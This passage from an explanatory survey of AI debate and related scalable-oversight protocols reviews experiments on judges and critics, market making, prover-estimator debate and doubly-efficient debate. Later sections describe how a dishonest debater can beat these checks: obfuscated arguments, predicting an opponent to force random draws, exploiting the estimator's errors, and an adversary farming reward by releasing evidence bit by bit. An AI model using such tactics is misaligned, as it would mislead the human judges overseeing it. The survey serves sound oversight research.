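| Debaters / judge | Judge's recall, critic right | Judge's recall, critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The critic did not cause the whole drop, because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which the judge would often get wrong anyway. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges mostly just accept the critic's verdict, although the prompts told them to verify it. The larger Qwen judge, which appears in this table, was among those that almost always checked, yet its checking evidently did not protect it well from a mistaken critic. This weakness is serious if the critic is less reliable than the judge.

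The critic helped mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited in the original paper, that rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting right answers barely changed. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. A single critique raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for right answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

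Rebuttals added almost nothing. In the pairs that benefited on code and logic, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not help the way a critic did. On code, it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's from 0.694 to 0.638. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once and the judge decides. Rebuttals may still be useful in training.

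They also propose an audit before anyone relies on debate. Developers would measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, then read transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The audit needs questions with known answers, which are scarce where people most want help with supervision, so developers would have to assume that results on checkable questions carry over to the rest.

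Even the known answers used to score a judge can be wrong. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's rate of approving programs marked wrong from 30%, when it saw the answer alone, to 90%. They traced the increase to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was scored as wrong for approving them. A review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks.

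### The dispute over macro-F1

One commenter on the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 favours judges that use both labels about equally. If half of the answers are right, a judge that guesses at random and says "correct" half of the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that says it 90% of the time has about 0.40, though both are right half of the time. Consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often, so debate might score higher than consultancy without improving their judgment.

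Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy has the opposite fault when most answers are right. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. They then calculated what random guessers would score if they said "correct" as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the guessers would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That gap of 0.011 is far too small to explain the observed gap of 0.14.

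They also used Youden's J, which adds the share of right answers the judge accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracts one. Random guessers score zero on average, however often they say "correct". Debate also significantly beat consultancy by this measure in all five rows where it had seemed to help.

The gains are therefore real, but macro-F1 overstates one of them. For the larger Qwen pair on maths, macro-F1 rises by 0.155 (15.5 points), while accuracy rises by only 2.5 points and balanced accuracy, the average of the two shares in Youden's J, by 6.3 points. In the other four rows, balanced accuracy rises by about as much as macro-F1.

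The commenter also doubted that the method was debate, since a critic that can agree with the proposer is closer to a second grader of the answer. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is not adversarial and plan to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions. The difference limits how far their results apply to adversarial debate, because their judges gained largely by adopting an honest critic's verdict, and a critic's verdict carries no information when its side is assigned.

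### Judges close to the debaters

Elasky and colleagues most directly tested what happens when the gap in ability between judge and debaters shrinks. They kept every answer and speech from their code debates but replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a better one, Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the debaters.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
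| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Working alone, the larger, better judge scored much higher than the smaller one, but with debate the two scored almost the same, so debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. Part of the original lead came from the first prompt, which instructed judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own test of the answer. In a sample of debates where both debaters were right but the smaller judge overruled them, the judge tended to invent faulty counterexamples. A simpler prompt raised the smaller judge's consultancy score and cut the lead to 0.073. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the lead was 0.019, which chance could explain.

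The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats, partly because the judge began to produce verdicts the software could not read. Debate still gave the judge no significant advantage.

The Qwen scores with a critic stayed near 0.84 whichever judge read the debate, another sign that the judges were adopting the critic's verdict. The experiment stops once the judge and critic are the same model, so it doesn't show what happens when the judge is stronger. A stronger judge could keep its own answers and score higher than the critic, or it could keep deferring and score lower than it would alone, like the 80% judge that gives way too often to a 65% debater.

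The larger commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges were also fairly close to Claude Opus 4.5, the debater. Their results varied:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |

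Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell significantly under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041).

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is intermediate, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater. This does not explain why GPT-5.2, a newer and generally stronger model, benefited. They also propose that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Most of these models already knew the relevant facts, so they made few errors that debate could correct, and there were many right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

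To see whether debate could correct a mistaken judge, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Debate raised accuracy from near 50% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9% for GPT-4o, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one, so the debates tended to reinforce its initial belief. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the model both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

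### Groups of judges

When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are statistically significant (p = .028).

In one experiment, discussing a debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's votes. Small groups of people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, though this rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was 62.2% after the discussion. People who deliberated with two AI models went from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither rise was significant.

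Panels of AI judges did worse. The experimenters gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic, with a narrow majority of each panel on one side. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting produced no significant gain. Requiring the copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022), mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned the correct answer during discussion. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

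The copies tended to conform. In three-judge panels, a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the rates were 54% and 5%. Minority judges with the correct view changed their answers somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, though the difference was not significant.

Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). Carro and colleagues varied the models and personas together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

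### Debaters weaker than the judge

Very few experiments use debaters clearly weaker than the judge. Of the studies in this section, only Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Engels and colleagues include such debates, both as part of a wider comparison. Carro and colleagues always used a debater they considered stronger than the judge. Elasky and colleagues had equally strong debaters and judge only when they replaced the judge. Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge in their 2026 training experiment.

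Engels and colleagues used 13 models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Two debaters argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge won if it chose the right one. The experimenters then gave each model one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D, using the formula from chess ratings:

P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

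With equal ratings, the judge is right half of the time. If it leads by 400 points, it is right 91% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading the judge as debaters. The pattern was similar for reading comprehension and logic, but on a fourth set, made up of yes-or-no questions, higher-rated models were not much better in either role. Engels and colleagues expected debaters' ratings not to rise with general ratings, since a more capable model argues both sides better. The same trend implies that a judge is about as accurate with debaters weaker than itself as with strong ones.

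This is not enough to show that weak debaters help. Engels and colleagues did not report how well each judge would have done alone, so a strong judge's success may come entirely from its own knowledge. They also used only 20 questions from each dataset, and their trend lines average debates with weak debaters together with all the others. The trends are also discouraging for judges much weaker than the debaters. When the debaters are 400 general rating points above the judge, the trends project a success rate of 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

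Jiang and colleagues prove that when a judge is at least as capable as the models it consults, consulting them is not guaranteed to help and can even do harm. Their proof uses two consultants who are each right half the time and always settle on the first one's answer. If the judge rejects a shared answer with only a small probability ε, its accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε/2. A judge that is right 80% of the time alone would therefore do much worse after consulting them. The harm arises because the judge is assumed to accept nearly every shared answer, so the result does not apply to a judge that takes account of how reliable its consultants are.

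*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studies what happens when stronger models read weaker models' reasoning. Three models answer a question, then read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over two rounds. The group's answer is decided by majority vote. There is no judge, and no model argues to win. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The table compares the majority vote before and after discussion.

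| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 3 Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |

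The vote before discussion already includes the weaker models' answers, so any later drop in accuracy comes from how the models responded to one another. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers to agree with their peers. Two Llamas and a Mistral lost about seven to eight points on every task. The weaker Mistral probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because three Llamas lost three to four points on the same kinds of questions. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini grouped with a Mistral lost little, and those small drops could be due to chance.

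The instructions may have encouraged the models to give way. They told each model to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice" and to update its answer, but did not mention that some of those agents were much less reliable. Discussion also raised accuracy in some mixed groups. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained three points on general knowledge and more than four on school maths, probably because the stronger model persuaded the weaker ones.

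## How do debates that score predictions work?

In a binary debate, a debater who admits doubt can lose to one who exaggerates. Suppose Bob correctly says that an answer is 90% likely to be right, and Alice says that it is certain. If the debater whose prediction is closer to the outcome wins, Alice wins nine times out of ten. A proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty, would give Bob the better score on average.

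Being able to express doubt matters even more when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot tell where the error is. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is the main reason for letting a debater answer with probabilities instead of pointing to a specific error.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could trace Alice's error to a single number because he knew the right counts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which he can't. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to guess which one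 to attack. Alice then divides that range into ten, and so on. After three rounds, Bob has one chance in 1,000 of still attacking a false claim. Otherwise the debate has moved to a true claim, which Alice can safely defend.

The judge can't reject an argument just because Bob says it is flawed. A dishonest Bob could claim that a long, correct proof must contain a mistake somewhere, and the judge would have trouble telling this from an honest objection.

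Beth Barnes, who introduced the problem in 2020 after it came up in debates between people, also sketched a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false statement F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is trivially true, while if A is true, only the second is false. Either way, one claim is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, and after ten levels she has 1,024 small claims, only one of them false. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes acknowledged that the recipe may not work for arbitrary statements, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

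### Market making

*AI safety via market making* replaces the two opposing debaters with a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure works as follows.

1. The predictor states the probability that the judge will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary, which can query the predictor, writes the argument that will move this prediction the most.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop moving.
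4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

If p_t is the prediction at step t, the two losses are:

Predictor: −p* log p_t − (1 − p*) log(1 − p_t)

Adversary: −|p_{t+1} − p_t|

The predictor's loss is the logarithmic scoring rule, a proper scoring rule that is lowest when p_t equals p*. The adversary's loss falls as the prediction moves further in either direction.

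Suppose the question is whether a bridge design meets the safety code. The predictor starts at 70%. The adversary points out that the main load calculation leaves out wind, and the prediction drops to 20%. The adversary then points out that an appendix covers wind, and the prediction rises to 75%. A third argument changes little. The judge reads everything and settles on 80%.

| Prediction | Predictor's loss | Movement after the next argument |
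|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.526 | 50 points |
| 20% | 1.332 | 55 points |
| 75% | 0.507 | 5 points (to the judge's 80%) |

A prediction of 80% gives the lowest possible loss here, 0.500. Every prediction is scored against the same final judgment, including the one the predictor makes before reading any arguments. Training therefore teaches the predictor to anticipate the objection about wind and the reply to it, and to predict about 80% from the start, so the developers can discard the adversary after training and deploy the predictor alone.

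The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. A trader who can change the probability of an event makes the most money by moving it as far as possible from the current price. If the price stays put even with such traders in the market, it presumably already reflects everything they could do. Similarly, if no argument can move a prediction, it should match what the judge would think after hearing every argument. For questions with longer answers, the predictor gives a probability distribution over all the texts the judge might write. The adversary earns the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

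The adversary is rewarded for moving the prediction in either direction, so it can also earn reward by exposing its own lies. If a false argument moved the prediction from 70% to 20%, a later argument that reveals the falsehood moves it back and earns the same reward again. Hubinger hopes the predictor will learn that the adversary's lies are always exposed, after which lying would no longer move the prediction. The design requires an adversary that maximizes only the reward from its next move. One that planned ahead could collect more reward by releasing evidence bit by bit, and it may also be able to exploit the predictor's predictability in other ways.

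The predictor learns the judge's settled opinion, which may be wrong. Some questions may also take the judge far longer to settle than any question used in training. A commenter on the post gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question people were still arguing about centuries later. Hubinger replied that nobody could say in advance what the predictor would answer, because that depends on how neural networks generalise.

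### The sum of N numbers

The main objection in the comments is that market making can settle fewer kinds of question than debate. The judge in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented, while a debate judge only has to recognise which of two arguments is better. The commenter argued that debate can therefore settle problems in the complexity class PSPACE, but market making only those in NP, which have solutions short enough for the judge to check.

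The commenter's example is a list of N numbers and a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. If N is 1,024, a debate can settle the total in ten halvings, as with the count of primes. In market making, the judge has no reason to believe an adversary who says "the first half adds up to 5,100", so to correct a wrong total, the adversary has to show the judge all 1,023 additions.

Hubinger answered that the adversary could quote the predictor. The judge would accept an argument of the form "the predictor gives 5,100 for the first half and 4,900 for the second, so the total is 10,000", which takes one addition to check. If the predictor is already right about every shorter list, the adversary can use those answers to correct any mistake the predictor makes about a longer one. Lists of one number are easy to get right, so by induction the predictor should become right about lists of every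 length. Hubinger argued that the same idea would, in theory, let market making solve every computable problem.

The reply requires the judge to trust answers it cannot verify, from a predictor that is still being trained. If each of the 1,023 additions has a 99.9% chance of being right, all of them are right only 36% of the time, so the judge would often reward a wrong total. Quotations can also be circular. The adversary might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by quoting the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by quoting its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. With sums, the judge can avoid circles by accepting only quotations about shorter lists. In a dispute about economic policy or a medical diagnosis, it is often unclear which of two questions is simpler, and I see no comparable rule that a judge could apply.

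Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with existing language models, without training them for it. One model played both predictor and adversary. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last predictions on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on average for Qwen3 models. For the GPT and Llama families, it rose by 0.7 to 5 points on four of the sets and fell by about a point on the fifth, which tested ideas of justice.

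These gains provide little evidence about market making as a training method. There was no separate judge, so the model was revising its own opinion, not predicting someone else's. It also had more time to reason before its last answer than before its first, which could explain some of the improvement. The stopping rule is loose, since it counts predictions of 45%, 55% and 60% as settled even though they fall on both sides of 50%. The gains were also uneven. Qwen3-8B improved by 11 to 18 points, while the much larger gpt-oss-120B never gained more than half a point on any set.

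### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscation by changing who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and Alice then has to show that his probabilities are wrong. If she has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she can do no better than guess.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the protocol in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of the 2025 version. It now works like this:

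1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
4. Bob states a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
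5. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and applies the rule to it. This checks whether his new probabilities agree with his old one.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 6 repeat for it. After d splits, a human judges the last subclaim directly.

Each check pays Alice

ρ⁻ᵏ × a × (outcome − p),

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice's call, a, is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The number k counts the splits still to come, including the current one, so it falls from d to 0. The payment works like a bet at Bob's price. By saying "too low", Alice buys for p a ticket that pays 1 if the claim comes out true, and by saying "too high" she sells one. She also receives an opening reward of ρ^−(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's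 first probability matches her original answer.

The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if the errors occur together in the most damaging way. When two thirds of a large set of papers support a claim decided by majority, ρ is 4. When 50 papers out of 99 support it, ρ is 50. An argument that needs all q of its steps to be right has ρ = q.

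### A worked round

Suppose the claim is that most of five trials found a drug effective. This is true because four did. Two of those four would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 2. There is one split, so d = 1. The opening reward is then worth up to 1/4, the consistency check up to 1/2, and the human check up to 1.

Alice truthfully says the claim is true. Bob gives it only a 30% chance of being true, which cuts her expected opening reward from 0.25 to 0.075. Alice says his probability is too low and lists the five trials as subclaims. Bob now has two main options.

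He can tell the truth about the trials. The majority then comes out true, which conflicts with his earlier 30%, and Alice gets ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35.

He can also stay consistent with his 30% by saying that there is a 70% chance that two of the four favourable trials are wrong, with every pair equally likely. Alice then gains nothing on average from the consistency check. But each favourable trial has a probability of only 65%, so Alice picks one and calls its probability too low. The human confirms that the trial was favourable, and she gains 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

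| Bob's strategy | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 30%, then tells the truth | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Says 30%, then stays consistent | 0.075 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.425 |

All amounts are averages over the random draws. Bob can halve his error, from 70 points to 35, by spreading it over the trials, but the next payment is twice as large, so he loses 0.175 either way. In general, stability means that an error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ at each split, and the payments grow by the same factor.

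Now suppose Alice is the liar and uses the ten ranges from the example of the 600-digit number. Bob says that the number is not prime, so she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This agrees with his first answer, so she gets no reward from the consistency check either. His answer gives each of Alice's claims a probability of 90%. If she picks a claim and says its probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero, so she gains nothing on average even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

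### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result for each debater. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average by being honest, however powerful Bob is. In the trial example, this is the 0.25 she receives from an honest Bob. The result for Bob does not depend on stability. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob, needing not too much more computation than she does, who keeps her average reward to at most

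P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make the margin η smaller by computing more. An unstable argument can therefore cost an honest Alice her reward, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

Together these results imply that Alice answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it. Two demanding conditions must each hold on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim, and her splits must be stable. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, each condition can fail on no more than about one question in 25,000.

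Bob also needs much more computation if Alice splits her claim into many parts, because he needs a probability for every combination. The bound on his size includes the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof builds his strategy by starting from equal probabilities and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, since each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but leaves open whether training would find him. Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train such agents in *When Debate Fails*, but the agents fell into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator.

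Scoring predictions can still require far fewer training debates than ordinary recursive debate. If Bob picks one of ten subclaims at random at each of three levels, he finds a single flaw in one of every 1,000 debates on average. With ρ = 4, the difference between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty shrinks only in proportion to 4³ = 64, so training needs on the order of 64 debates to get a useful signal.

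One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the protocol assumes they have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments Bob has no defence against. The protocol therefore protects Bob when neither debater can find the flaw, but not when Alice can find it and he can't.

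Barnes doubted that the protocol should change anyone's mind about how serious obfuscation is. Barnes thought it didn't solve the original examples, where the aim was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that it excluded arguments in which every step has to be right. The corrected definition doesn't strictly exclude such arguments, but with ρ = q, the reward for honesty shrinks as fast as the full tree of subclaims grows, and the protocol loses its advantage over checking everything. How much this matters depends on how often a true conclusion has a stable argument. Many scientific claims rest on several independent lines of evidence, while a mathematical proof usually fails if one step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for the rest.

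### A guarantee for each question

Prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average. Alice could still be wrong on a small share of questions, and Bob is not guaranteed to defeat her on any particular one. Bob's best strategy also depends on hers. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that removes both limitations for the same class of problems. Bob uses probabilities to decide what to check but no longer states them, so the protocol is not strictly prediction-scored debate.

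Alice splits her claim as before, but now she also says which subclaims are true. Bob looks for sets of subclaims that would reverse her conclusion if she were wrong about all of them. He gives every subclaim a weight, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible while giving each of these sets a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ of the stability condition. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once because her argument is too delicate. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d splits, a human checks the last answer.

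In the trial example, Alice says that four of the five trials were favourable. Her conclusion that most were favourable can be false only if at least two of those four claims are false, so Bob gives each of the four a weight of ½, for a sum of 2. If her conclusion is false, he therefore picks a false claim at least half of the time. The same reasoning holds at every level, so if Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob follows the error down to the human check with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does and whatever the question is.

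An honest Alice who has a suitable argument always wins. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a Stackelberg equilibrium would. The protocol is also less demanding for Bob, who has to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. He could therefore play his part even if he knew much less about the subject than Alice.

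The protocol must be run many times to catch errors reliably. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. Catching it with 95% probability takes up to 191 runs, each ending in one question to a human. In general, about ρᵈ log n runs make the chance of missing an error very small for a problem of size n. By comparison, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 questions if every claim were split into 99 papers. Prover-estimator debate needs only one human judgment per debate, but that judgment provides a noisy reward for training, not a reliable verdict on the question being debated.

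Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. In the same example, any such protocol needs at least 58 human judgments to be right 95% of the time. Both results treat the human's answers as true by definition, so they don't account for human error. If the human wrongly rejected 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of failing at least one of 191 runs. Developers would have to tolerate some failures, and would need more runs to tell a liar from an unlucky honest debater.

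## What goes wrong when a debater can predict the other's predictions?

The protocol of Li and colleagues catches lies only if Alice cannot predict which of her subclaims Bob will check. Suppose she claims that four of five trials were favourable when only two were. If Bob checks one of those four at random, he finds a lie half the time. If he always checks the first trial on her list, she can put a true one first and he will never catch her. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same language model, she may well be able to predict such habits, because she has them too.

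Other protocols can fail in similar ways, although Alice has to foresee something different in each.

### Forcing a random draw

Doubly-efficient debate depends on random numbers at many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it for long tasks that a person could check in full given enough time, such as reviewing the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater, Alice, does the task and writes out every step. The other, Bob, looks for a mistake. The judge checks only the step Bob points to, so the number of human judgments does not grow with the task's length.

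People disagree about some steps, such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The protocol handles these by simulating the answer of a randomly chosen person:

1. Alice states the probability p that the answer is yes.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part, so 0.7 + 0.5 becomes 0.2.
4. The answer is yes if the result is at most p, and no otherwise.
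5. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then collects a sample of human answers, and Alice loses if p is too far from the share who said yes.

The size of that sample depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final result is to errors in individual steps. If no step's probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer is off by less than Kδ. K is low for an average of many people's opinions, but very high for whether the number of people who say yes is odd or even, because a single changed opinion reverses that result. With the constants in the published proof, one check needs about 20 million human answers even when K is 1.

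Steps 2 and 3 stop either debater from controlling the draw only if neither can predict the other's number. If Bob's number is random and independent of Alice's, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever number she picks. But suppose p is 0.6, Alice wants a yes, and she predicts that Bob will say 0.85. She says 0.45, the sum is 1.30, and the result is 0.30, which counts as yes. If 60% of reviewers would accept each of ten borderline studies, an honest simulation accepts all ten only 0.6% of the time, but Alice can get all ten accepted every time by predicting Bob's number at each draw.

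Her guesses can be rough. Any result from 0 to 0.6 gives her a yes, so if she aims for 0.3, Bob's number can differ from her guess by up to 0.3 in either direction. To force an answer that has only a 1% probability, she would need to guess his number to within 0.005. The table shows her chances when her guess is close enough only some of the time and useless otherwise.

| How often Alice's guess is close enough | One step goes her way | Ten steps in a row |
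|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 0.6% |
| Half of the time | 80% | 11% |
| 90% of the time | 96% | 66% |
| Always | 100% | 100% |

Bob cannot defeat Alice by stopping the debate, because the judge checks only the probability she stated, not how the draw came out. The judge would find that 60% of people really do accept the study and rule for Alice. In a task with thousands of steps, she needs to force only the few draws that affect the conclusion, so the record as a whole can look ordinary.

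Irving and colleagues described this problem in 2018, for debates about simulations that include random noise. Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. They considered fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but doubted that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulation was chaotic. They also considered letting Bob present another plausible run with a different outcome, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a fair simulation, so they left the problem open. Joint random draws solve the problem only if neither debater can predict the other.

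Brown-Cohen and colleagues have each debater put its request to a copy of the other that cannot communicate with the rest of the debate. This stops Alice from reading Bob's number, but she can still guess it. Their proof assumes that the honest debater draws its number independently of everything else, but a language model that makes up a number may not.

The remedy is to take the random numbers from a source outside both debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this in the computer-checked version of their proof, and they specify "trusted randomness" for prover-estimator debate.

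### Steering towards the estimator's mistakes

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, is supposed to look for mistakes by Bob, the estimator. In the proof that honesty is rewarded, she picks the subclaim where his probability is furthest from the truth. This is useful correction unless a known weakness of Bob's lets her score higher by answering the original question incorrectly, in which case it becomes exploitation.

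The rewards make this a real danger. With a stability parameter ρ of 4 and three levels of splitting, a correct answer to the original question earns Alice at most 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. Suppose Bob assigns 80% probability to a kind of claim that is true only 75% of the time. If Alice reaches such a claim at the last level and says his probability is too high, she gains 0.05 on average, about thirteen times the maximum for a correct original answer. If a wrong original answer lets her reach such a claim in an additional 8% of her debates, it earns her more than a correct one.

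The theorem excludes this case by assuming that Bob makes almost no mistakes that Alice can find. In this example, it guarantees that Alice answers correctly 95% of the time only if her average gain from his mistakes stays below 0.00004 per debate. The bound on Bob's size grows with the inverse square of this limit, so halving the limit quadruples the bound.

In the proof, Bob predicts Alice. Her strategy is fixed, and he can consult it at every stage of his calculation to find out which errors she would notice. The order in which they learn therefore matters. If Alice learns faster than Bob, training rewards her for finding weaknesses that he would soon have corrected. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that she learns mostly from debates in which he has already adapted to her.

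They also prevent Alice from fitting her evidence to Bob's estimate. At the last level, she has to give the evidence behind the subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate. If she could see that Bob had given it a 90% probability, she could supply evidence that made the subclaim false.

### Releasing evidence in instalments

In market making, the adversary's reward for each argument is how far it moves the prediction. An adversary that plans ahead can therefore get more reward by moving the prediction back and forth.

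| Predictions | Total movement |
|---|---|
| 50% → 90% | 40 points |
| 50% → 60% → 75% → 90% | 40 points |
| 50% → 70% → 40% → 90% | 100 points |

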